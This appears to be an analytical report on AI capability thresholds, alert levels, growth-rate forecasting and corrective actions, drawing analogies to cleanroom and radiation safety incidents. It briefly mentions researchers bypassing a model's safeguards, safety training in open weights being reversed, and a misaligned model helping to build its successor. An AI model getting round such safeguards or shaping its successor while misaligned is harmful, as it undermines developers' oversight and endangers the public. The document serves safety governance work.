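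The rate is also hard to measure precisely. Staff from METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and examined an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. About a year of data was therefore not enough to tell whether the rate had doubled.

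METR's overall judgement was also about two, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

A company that waits for a clear result may respond late. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it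 plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's own announcement came on 10 November, almost four months after 15 July.

A lower warning level could have shortened the wait. If the policy had also set duties for a rate of 1.5 times the baseline, an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 would have been good evidence for starting those duties, even while the company was still unsure whether the rate had reached 2.

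A regression chart would also be slow to detect a doubled rate. If the doubling time suddenly falls from four months to two, models move one doubling further above the old trend every four months, so they take six months to reach the limit of 1.5 doublings above it. By then the time horizon has grown eightfold, instead of the 2.8-fold expected from the old trend.

Companies may have better evidence about the AI research threshold than about others. Google DeepMind may use information about how much AI is speeding up its work to assess its own AI research thresholds. It doesn't have to allow for more determined outsiders when assessing them, because it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

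### How far below the threshold an alert has to be

The growth rate determines how early a warning has to come. Suppose the developer sets its capability threshold at a time horizon of 100 hours, the point at which it decides severe harm becomes possible. If it runs a full assessment every six months and the time horizon still doubles every four months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between assessments.

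An alert threshold of 50 hours, half the capability threshold, can leave the developer without warning. A model that scores 49 hours in January doesn't reach it, and by July the newest model scores 139 hours, about 1.4 times the capability threshold. To get a warning, the developer must set the alert at or below about 35 hours (100/2.8).

In general, if L is the capability threshold, T the time between assessments and D the doubling time, the highest alert level that gives a warning in time is L × 2^(−T/D). The safety buffer here is a ratio, not a fixed number of points as it was on the 100-point test described earlier.

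Suppose the developer sets the alert at 30 hours. At a four-month doubling time, models take about seven months to go from 30 hours to the capability threshold of 100 hours. The developer may have less time than that, because a model could score 29 hours at one assessment and its successor 82 hours at the next, six months later. That would leave only five weeks before the threshold. If safeguards take three months to build, the alert has to be at 21 hours or lower.

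If the doubling time falls to two months, the 30-hour alert gives only 3.5 months of warning, which is shorter than the assessment interval. The successor to the 29-hour model would then score 232 hours.

### What measured growth rates cover

The four-month doubling time is close to recent measurements, but those measurements have changed quickly. METR (2026) reports that the time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates for hacking tasks, made three months apart, and a newer estimate for METR's software tasks.

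| Growth rate | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Highest alert for a 100-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7 times | 59 hours |
| Software, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 1.8 times | 55 hours |
| Hacking, AISI's estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 41 hours |
| Software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 2.7 times | 37 hours |
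| The example | 4 months | 2.8 times | 35 hours |
| Twice the example's rate | 2 months | 8 times | 12 hours |

*The last two columns assume steady growth and an assessment every six months.*

A developer that used AISI's first estimate might have set its alert at 59 hours. At the growth rate in the second estimate, the successor to a model just below that alert would have reached about 140 hours six months later.

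AISI's figures describe self-contained tasks in which a model finds and exploits a weakness, with 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The token limit makes older and newer models comparable but understates what the newer ones can do. Leaving out any single model changes the February estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were part of a new, faster trend.

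The tests also have too few long tasks to keep up with rising capability. Only six of AISI's hacking tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Both sets of tasks could show that a model had reached a time horizon of 10 hours, but neither could show that it had reached 100. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

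Growth rates are more dependable than time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, that is almost five months of progress. If the measured time horizons are too low by that much, the 30-hour alert leaves about two months instead of seven.

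Equal ratios may not represent equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time measured over the easy stretch would be too short for later models. The developer should estimate the rate from models in the range just below its alert, even though this leaves it with fewer readings.

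### Jumps between models

The calculations so far assume smooth growth, but a new model can be well ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Most test whether a model can build an exploit, a working attack on a known flaw. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend measured since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

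At a four-month doubling time, seven months of progress multiplies the score by 3.4. A jump of that size would take a model expected to score 29 hours to 98, using up the whole buffer of the 30-hour alert. A 13-month jump would take it to about 276 hours.

This conversion assumes that a jump on Epoch AI's index would be worth the same number of months of progress on a time-horizon test, which may not be true. The size of a jump also varies by ability. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview found many more software flaws than before, but Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from the model and how much from a large rise in spending on the search. A developer should base its allowance for jumps on the ability closest to its capability threshold.

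In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) placed GPT-5.6 Sol, like Mythos Preview, far above the earlier trend and described the two models as an apparent break in it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports another abrupt change, on a simulated attack against a well-secured network. With the models' safeguards against hacking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. If a developer had set its alert at one success in ten attempts, the first model to trigger it would have been one that always succeeded.

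On the developer's regression chart, whose limit is six months ahead of the trend, a model like Mythos Preview would give a signal, but one like GPT-5.5 would not. The signal would come only when the developer tested the new model. To get an earlier warning, the developer has to allow for the jump in capability when it sets the alert level.

The simplest way to allow for a jump of J months is to add J to the assessment interval, T. The highest alert level is then L × 2^(−(T + J)/D), where L is the capability threshold and D is the doubling time. With a six-month interval, a seven-month jump and a four-month doubling time, the exponent is −13/4 and the alert level is about 10 hours, a tenth of the capability threshold.

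### Accumulated dose as a precedent

Radiation protection has the closest precedent for rising capability, because a worker's total dose for the year can only rise. Suppose an employer wants to keep every worker below 20 mSv a year and reviews the totals every three months. Someone who receives 2 mSv a month could add 6 mSv before the next review, so the employer should act at 14 mSv or lower. For someone who receives 4 mSv a month, it should act at 8 mSv or lower. The University of Michigan's ALARA levels, by contrast, stay the same whatever the worker's monthly dose.

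Doses add up, so the buffer is a fixed number of millisieverts as long as the monthly dose stays the same. More importantly, the employer controls how fast the total grows. When it reaches 14 mSv, the employer can move the worker to an office, and the total will stay at 14 until the count restarts in January. The employer can also estimate a job's dose in advance. If a meter shows 0.5 mSv an hour and the repair takes four hours, the worker will receive about 2 mSv.

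A developer only partly controls its rate of progress. It can train models less often or with less computing power, but it can't calculate in advance how much ability a given amount of computing will produce. Even if it stops training, users may find prompts and tools that get more out of its existing models, and other developers will keep training theirs.

Periodic reviews can't prevent a sudden exposure, such as when someone walks into a room with an unshielded source. Employers rely instead on locked doors, switches that cut off an X-ray machine when a door opens, and dosimeters that sound an alarm immediately. The closest AI equivalent would be to secure a new model before anyone knows its score, in case it is far ahead of the trend.

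### Would more frequent checks or better forecasts be enough?

If models improve smoothly, frequent checks solve much of the problem. With monthly assessments and a four-month doubling time, the time horizon grows by only 19% between checks, and the alert could be as high as 84 hours. Monthly assessments are feasible, though not easy. METR runs about 1,000 attempts for each model. These could in theory finish in a day, but checks for cheating and failures in METR's systems usually stretch an evaluation to at least one or two weeks.

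Frequent checks give less protection against jumps. Allowing for a seven-month jump, the highest alert level is 10 hours with an assessment every six months, 17 hours with one every three months and 25 hours with one every month. Even with continuous testing, the level would be just under 30 hours, because the next model could exceed the capability threshold through the jump alone. An alert level of 84 hours would also leave only one month to respond.

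This reasoning treats each new model as a single step, but a developer can also test versions still in training. Epoch AI notes that an early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the one that outside organisations received in April was much stronger. AISI also found that a later version of the model did better in its tests. If the developer tests every few weeks during training, it may see part of a jump in capability before the model is finished. This is the best argument for frequent checks, and a reason to tie them to stages of training as well as to dates.

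Using a forecast growth rate instead of an out-of-date one could help, but recent forecasts have been too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Suppose the developer plans for growth at 1.3 times the old rate. It then expects scores to grow by a factor of 3.9 in six months and sets its alert at 26 hours, without allowing for jumps. If the rate doubles instead, a model that scores 25 hours, just below the alert, will be followed six months later by one that scores 200 hours.

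Mowshowitz thinks people should have expected the acceleration, since six weeks before METR's report Anthropic had published an estimate of it as at least 1.5 times. But outsiders had poorer data than Anthropic. With public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. Results from unreleased models made this argument much harder to believe.

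The growth rate may also keep changing. Cotra argues that faster research could produce better AI researchers, which would speed up research again. If each doubling took three quarters as long as the one before, a 10-hour alert would leave just under 10 months before models reach 100 hours, instead of 13. Staff can test more often or lower the alert, but they may notice the change only after a model has improved faster than they expected.

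A forecast is more useful for scheduling the next assessment than for justifying a high alert. The developer can take a pessimistic doubling time, such as two months, and work out how soon a model could reach 100 hours if it also jumped by a factor of 3.4. It should then test again within about five months after a reading of 5 hours, three months after 10 hours, and five weeks after 20 hours. At 30 hours, the jump alone would take a model past 100 hours, so the developer should have its safeguards ready before it trains another model.

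### A set of warning levels for the example

The table combines the regression chart, the rate test and two fixed levels below the capability threshold. It assumes a four-month doubling time, an allowance for a seven-month jump and an assessment every six months until a model reaches the alert threshold.

| Level | Value | How the developer sets it | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend signal | 2.8 times the forecast time horizon | Three standard deviations of past scatter | Confirm the result and recalculate the levels below |
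| Rate signal | 1.5 times the baseline rate | Halfway to a doubled rate | Lower the alert threshold or assess more often |
| Alert threshold | 10 hours | Six months of growth plus the jump | Assess the model closely, start preparing safeguards and test every month |
| Action limit | 25 hours | One month of growth plus the jump | Finish the safeguards before training another model |
| Capability threshold | 100 hours | Analysis of how the model could cause severe harm | Use or release the model only with adequate safeguards |

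The alert threshold and action limit do not guarantee two separate warnings. If a model scores 9.9 hours, six months of growth and a jump could bring its successor to 94 hours. The successor would pass both levels at once and be only just below the capability threshold.

For hacking, a developer that adopted these values now would probably start above the alert level. Even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt.

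The values also depend on the growth rate. At 1.5 times the baseline rate, the doubling time is 2.7 months and the alert threshold has to fall from 10 hours to about 6. A model that needed no response when staff tested it and scored it at 8 hours is then above the threshold.

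## What can be corrected after a limit is passed

After the glove incident, the drug plant could correct almost everything by sterilising the stopper track and rejecting one batch. An employer can correct less, because moving a worker to an office stops the dose from rising but does not remove the 32 mSv the worker has already received.

An AI developer could do roughly what the plant did by deleting the model, provided nobody else has a copy. Developers are reluctant to do this because the dangerous ability usually comes with the useful ones. For example, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. In 2026, developers and the US government tried four less drastic actions.

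### Reducing the ability itself

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later stage, where the model practises and is rewarded for success. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

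It then measured the effect on the model's ability to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot released the two models 99 days apart, so if the score rose steadily between releases, the cuts undid about 16 days of progress. Measured by the odds of solving a task, a fairer comparison when scores approach 100%, they undid about 27 days.

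Users can also make up some of the difference by making more attempts. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that solves 81% of tasks in three attempts would solve about 94% in five. The model probably can't solve some tasks however many times it tries, so the real gain would be smaller.

The cuts look better by Moonshot's own standard, which was to avoid extending what freely available models can do. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored below the 85.7% that DeepSeek's rival open model got on the same test, but would have scored above it without the cuts.

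According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training but still passes exchanges flagged as hacking risks to an older model. The company evidently did not expect the omission to be enough.

### Restricting who can use the model

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before similar models became common. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company was then adding about 150 organisations.

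In that announcement, dated 2 June, Anthropic also said that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. Seven days later the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before.

A developer can restrict access to a model within a day and lift the restriction just as fast, which helps if the first judgement was too cautious. But the developer should state in advance what evidence it needs before opening the model to everyone, as a drug plant does before releasing a batch on hold.

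### Withdrawing a released model

Three days after Fable 5 became public, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the version for vetted organisations, which has fewer safeguards (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it cut off all users of both models.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested older and weaker models. Many found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 removed little danger, because an attacker could have used another model.

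The order is easier to defend as containment. The drug plant's manager also put batches on hold before anyone knew the cause, but the order caused much more disruption. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a product used by hundreds of millions of people and objected that the government's letter gave no details of the concern.

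The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had left the model's abilities unchanged but trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

Withdrawing a model also does not take back the answers it has already given. Anyone who used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June to find a flaw still had the answer afterwards, just as a worker who is moved to office work keeps the radiation dose already received.

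### Delaying the next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a six-week wait before the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is about 6% of the six weeks, although the forecasters think the estimate is slightly too low. A plant that stops its filling line fills no vials, but Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits, so the run that starts in January can use whatever the staff have learned since November.

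A rule that slows the research itself does more. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the forecasters' model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each new model, but it is still short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

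These figures measure how far a delay postpones dangerous AI in general. A developer may care more about having safeguards ready for its own next model, and a six-week delay can give it the full six weeks to work on them. In the earlier example, where safeguards took three months to build, that would be about half the time needed.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer can restrict or withdraw a model only if it has kept the weights on computers it controls. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, copy it and run it privately. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that has released a model's weights can no longer monitor use, ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests still has some effect, but people with the weights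 can often reverse that training easily. They could also train the model on the security tasks that Moonshot left out.

A developer that publishes its models therefore has to make its corrections before release, and should allow for everything that outsiders might add later. In AISI's tests, the best recent models could complete hacking tasks about seven times as long when given a larger token budget. A developer can cap the budget only if it keeps the model private, so one that publishes and has a capability threshold of 100 hours should release only models that score below about 14 hours on the smaller budget. The figure should be lower still to allow for better tools and further training.

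Keeping weights private doesn't stop other developers from reaching the same level. According to Maier, nobody at Moonshot set out to teach the model to hack; it picked up the ability from broad coding data. Any company that trains a strong coding model may get a similar result.

AISI found that the leading open models of mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer gap held for Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would have appeared between August and November. AISI warns against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like it within 6 to 12 months.

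Tests of Kimi K3 in July support the longer estimate. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model well behind the best models. Kimi K3 took complete control of the target program in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which only four public models had done before, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

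### Acting on exposure instead of the hazard

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a radioactive source, and exposure is people's contact with it. A lead wall or a locked door reduces exposure but leaves the source as strong as before. Most responses to dangerous AI capabilities also reduce exposure and leave the capability unchanged. These include the filters, identity checks and protection of model weights that developers' safety frameworks call for.

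| Action | Effect on the hazard | Effect on exposure | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting material from training | Slightly smaller | None | More attempts or further training |
| Restricting access | None | Only vetted users have the model | Theft of the weights or a rival's model |
| Withdrawing a model | None | Users lose access | Theft of the weights or a rival's model |
| Delaying the next model | Arrives slightly later | None | Continued research or a rival's model |

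Shielding is more dependable than a filter, because attackers can search for gaps in a filter. Lead that stops 99% of the radiation cuts a worker's dose to a hundredth. If a filter stops 99% of an attacker's attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 300 of them has a 95% chance of getting at least one through, and one may be enough to cause harm. If the developer monitors the attempts and bans the attacker after ten are blocked, the chance falls to about 10%, at least until the attacker opens another account.

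A hospital can lock up waste containing iodine-131 for 80 days, or ten half-lives, after which about a thousandth of the radioactivity remains. But a model keeps all its abilities while its release is restricted, and other developers are catching up in the meantime.

### Could restriction and safeguards be enough?

Hospitals have used strong radioactive sources for decades without weakening them, because they harm people only through exposure. By the same reasoning, a developer doesn't have to make a model less capable if it can control how people use it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes such an arrangement, in which Fable 5.2, which is public, and Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

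There is good evidence that such safeguards can work. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic, government institutes and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. By the end of June nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a comparison by the nonprofit SaferAI. The open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the testers could not finish the hacking test. Safeguards can also leave most sessions uninterrupted. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic reported that its safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

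Restriction can even lead to a permanent correction. If a partner uses Mythos Preview to find and repair a flaw, the flaw stays fixed when an open model catches up. But the head start has to be long enough for the repair, and Anthropic now considers checking, reporting and repairing flaws to be slower than finding them. Fewer such repairs are possible for other dangers; for example, nobody can make people immune to a new pathogen in a few weeks.

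Relying on safeguards is therefore most defensible when a hacking model's weights stay secret and its developer's rivals are either well behind or equally careful. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how far one country can secure those conditions. As Lifland reads him, Amodei thinks the risk could become very small with little international coordination. Lifland thinks reducing it that much would take many years of slower development. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an agreement between the two countries.

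The case is weaker when the danger comes from the developer's own use of the model. Barring outside users does nothing about a misaligned model that helps to build its successor, since the exposure happens inside the company. An equivalent of the locked door would be a rule against using the model for that work. Anthropic's 14-day wait is such a rule, but it ends on schedule whatever the staff have found, unless the company also decides what result would extend it.

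## How alert and action systems fail, and how to audit one

A correct reading protects people only if someone acts on it. A Massachusetts pharmacy did not act on its readings for most of 2012, the year its drugs caused a fatal outbreak of meningitis. Workers at a Japanese nuclear plant did not believe their dosimeters in March 2011, ten days after the government had raised their dose limit.

### Excursions without a response

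The New England Compounding Center prepared injectable drugs in cleanrooms and tested the rooms for microbes. It found mould or bacteria at its alert or action levels in 37 of the 38 weeks before it shut down, according to *Two Former New England Compounding Center Pharmacists Sentenced*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts. The company did not remove the contamination or stop production.

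That autumn, patients who had received NECC's steroid injections, mostly for pain, began to develop fungal infections. The company had shipped 17,676 doses from three suspect lots, and more than 14,000 people had already received an injection, according to a House Energy and Commerce Committee staff memo, *The Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* (2012). A year later, the US public health agency, CDC (2013), had counted 751 infections and 64 deaths. In 2019, federal prosecutors put the totals at 793 patients and more than 100 deaths.

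A cleanroom can have alerts in 37 of 38 weeks and still be clean. If a clean plant sets its alert level so that 5% of plates exceed it by chance, and reads 70 plates a week, it will have at least one alert in 97% of weeks.

NECC's individual results are much stronger evidence. The FDA's inspection report (2012) lists eight plates that staff touched after preparing drugs inside the production hoods, where sterile products are most exposed. Two were overgrown with bacteria and a third was half overgrown. NECC did not identify the microbes, investigate the results or assess the drugs made in those hoods on the same days. Its records omit the drug's name for three of the plates, including two of the worst, so an investigator would have had trouble working out which patients were at risk.

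The overgrown plates dated from 3 January and 12 April. The FDA later wanted doctors to alert patients who had received certain NECC products from 21 May onwards, so a prompt response to either plate might have come in time. This is uncertain because the microbes on the plates may not have been the ones that reached the vials. NECC also had no evidence that the steam steriliser it used for such drugs worked, but investigating an overgrown plate would have given it good reason to check the steriliser too.

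NECC's sterility tests of the steroid were also falsely reassuring. Its records showed that the tests had found nothing, and it shipped two of the recalled lots before it had the results. The FDA then tested 50 vials from one lot and found microbes in all of them. A developer would make a similar mistake if it dismissed a high score on one capability test because a weaker test had found no danger.

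Nobody reviewed the results effectively, either. Annette Robinson, who monitored the cleanrooms, testified that she had learned the job by shadowing her predecessor. R&D World reports that she struggled to get the owner, Barry Cadden, to attend their monthly meetings about the results.

Yang and colleagues recommend that designated, qualified people make decisions about alert and action levels. They also suggest that a plant can cap the number of excursions in one area over a given period. If NECC had allowed no more than two of these contaminated plates in any three months, it would have reached the cap on 15 June and exceeded it on 21 June, even if someone had found an excuse for each plate.

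### Alarms that people do not believe

On 24 March 2011, three contractors were laying cable in the turbine building of Unit 3 at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which an earthquake and tsunami had wrecked 13 days earlier. Their dosimeters sounded an alarm, but they kept working. *Result of the investigation on exposure to radiation of workers*, a 2011 statement from the plant's operator, TEPCO, gives their doses as more than 170 mSv. Two had contaminated skin on their legs and went to hospital with possible radiation burns.

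They disbelieved the alarm because a survey the day before had found little radiation in the area. TEPCO concluded that they did not realise conditions had changed, and one of them reportedly thought the dosimeter was broken. But overnight about 15 cm of water had collected in the basement, and the radiation at its surface was about 400 mSv an hour.

The three were in contact with the water for about three hours, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update* (2011). If the dose rate was steady, it was just under 60 mSv an hour. At that rate, they would have received about 10 mSv each if the alarm had sounded at the start and they had left within ten minutes.

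TEPCO responded by instructing workers to recognise the alarm and evacuate when it sounds. Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, also ordered the company to improve its radiation controls, as the agency reported in *Survey result of workers' exposure in the turbine building of Unit 3* (2011). The instruction is sensible, but the company had also not told the workers what it already knew about conditions in the Unit 1 turbine building. An official apologised and said that a warning might have prevented the exposure, according to the news report *TEPCO did not pass on information about contaminated water*. A new survey before each shift would also have helped, since the workers were relying on one that was a day out of date.

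Testers of AI models may be similarly tempted to blame a fault in the grading program when a new model scores far above the last one. That explanation is plausible, and last month's low score seems to support it. Restricting access to the model first and looking for the fault afterwards is the equivalent of leaving the building. If the score turns out to be wrong, the restriction will have delayed the developer by a few days.

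### When most alarms are false

People also learn to ignore a system that is usually wrong. Suppose a plant has a real problem in one week out of 50, and its alarm detects the problem 90% of the time. If the alarm also sounds in 30% of the other weeks, only about 6% of alarms are real, and staff have good reason to doubt them. If the plant cuts false alarms to 2% of those weeks, nearly half of alarms are real, which is often enough to take each one seriously.

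An alarm can be worth obeying even when workers doubt it. If the Fukushima workers had believed there was only a 6% chance that their dosimeters were right, the expected saving from leaving would still have been about 10 mSv per alarm (6% of the roughly 165 mSv they could have avoided). That is half a worker's average annual limit, and leaving would have interrupted work only briefly. The first response to an alarm should cause little disruption, because people are more likely to follow a rule that stops work for ten minutes than one that closes the site, especially if they suspect a false alarm.

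Staff who trust every alarm can still get more than they can handle. The steady cleanroom described earlier produces about 19 alerts a week by chance. If its staff can follow up only ten of them, in the order they arrive, the backlog grows by nine a week. After 38 weeks, 342 alerts are waiting, and a new one will wait about 34 weeks, by which time patients will have received the drug.

The simplest remedy is to raise the alert level, but then the plant will also miss more real problems. It may do better to sort the alerts by urgency first. Staff could examine an overgrown plate the same day and tally single-colony results once a week, since a cluster of them matters more than any one. A developer could respond at once to a score far above the alert threshold and hold marginal ones for a weekly review, provided nobody releases the models in the meantime.

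### Japan's higher emergency limit

Japan raised the dose limit for emergency work at Fukushima Daiichi from 100 to 250 mSv on 14 March 2011. The IAEA put the three contractors' doses at 170 to 180 mSv, above the old limit but within the new one.

In raising the dose limit from 100 to 250 mSv, the government weighed the risk to workers' health against the benefit of protecting local people's lives and property, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Enforcement of the Ministerial Ordinance for Partial Revision of the Ordinance* (2015). In 2011 the ministry said the increase was unavoidable if the disaster was to be kept from getting worse, and also mentioned reassuring the public. The old limit could also have left the plant short of workers, according to the news report *Nuclear watchdog proposes raising maximum radiation dose to 250 millisieverts*. If a task exposes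 people to 50 mSv an hour, each can work for two hours under a limit of 100 mSv and five hours under a limit of 250 mSv, so the plant needs fewer than half as many people.

International guidance supported some flexibility. The same news report gives 500 mSv as the ICRP's level for rescue workers in nuclear emergencies. The Ministry of the Environment's *ICRP Recommendations and Responses of the Japanese Government* shows that the ICRP sets no dose limit for informed volunteers on rescue missions if the benefit to others outweighs the risk to the rescuer. Under the linear no-threshold model, increasing a dose from 100 to 250 mSv raises the added risk of fatal cancer from about 0.5% to 1.25%.

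The way officials made the decision is harder to defend. Members of the government's radiation council discussed it by email. Iida (2026), in *TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, accepts that the government was under pressure but objects that it raised the limit without checking that the new value was valid. *Re-establishment of post-accident procedures for setting emergency dose limits* (2019) also describes many problems with how the government set and applied the new limit.

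About 20,000 people did emergency work at the plant while the higher limit was in force. Of these, 174 received more than 100 mSv, and six exceeded even 250 mSv. The plant ran short of dosimeters and measured internal contamination late, and no limit does much to protect workers if their employer learns their doses only after they have exceeded it.

The government did withdraw the exception. It restricted the higher limit to fewer kinds of work on 1 November 2011 and ended it on 16 December, once the reactors were stable. In 2015 it then wrote rules for the next emergency, which took effect in April 2016:

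- Specified events bring the higher limit into force, such as radiation of 5 microsieverts an hour at the site boundary.
- The limit can never exceed 250 mSv. The ministry chose this ceiling partly because doses somewhere between 250 and 600 milligrays begin to reduce the number of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell.
- It covers only trained workers who have agreed to the conditions and whose main task is to prevent a catastrophe.
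- The minister must publish the limit, and reduce or lift it as soon as the situation allows.

A developer could write similar rules for its own thresholds before it needs them. If it might one day use a model without the required safeguards, for example to repair software during a large cyberattack, it could decide now who may authorise that, for which tasks and until when.

### Justified revision or drift?

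Alert levels sometimes need to be revised. A plant that installs a better air filter should lower its alert level, and a developer whose forecasts prove too pessimistic may be able to raise one. A revision is easier to trust if it follows a change in, for example, the instrument, the interval between checks or the evidence about harm, and not just an unwelcome reading.

The University of Michigan can raise the investigation level for people who keep exceeding it, but it looks at their work first. A review committee can investigate why their doses are high, examine how they handle the radioactive material and recommend ways to reduce exposure. It may then consider a higher level for that person or group only. Levels could still drift upward if the radiation policy committee approved every request, but an inspector could see that from the committee's minutes.

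Google DeepMind can move an alert threshold after a model has passed it, which is reasonable if the old threshold was too cautious. But the people who judge that the model is still far from the critical level benefit from that judgement, because it spares them the work of preparing safeguards. The framework calls for a review at least once a year, which covers the company's own adherence, and internal governance bodies see the result. It does not set out a step like Michigan's minutes, in which a regulator could read why a particular alert threshold was moved.

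An auditor can check such a move against the formula for alert levels. In the earlier example, an assessment every six months and a doubling time of four months gave an alert threshold of about 10 hours. Suppose a model scores 11 hours and staff want to raise the alert to 14. The new value is consistent with the formula only if they start assessing models about every 4.3 months or can show that the doubling time has lengthened to about 4.6 months. Otherwise, the increase counts as drift.

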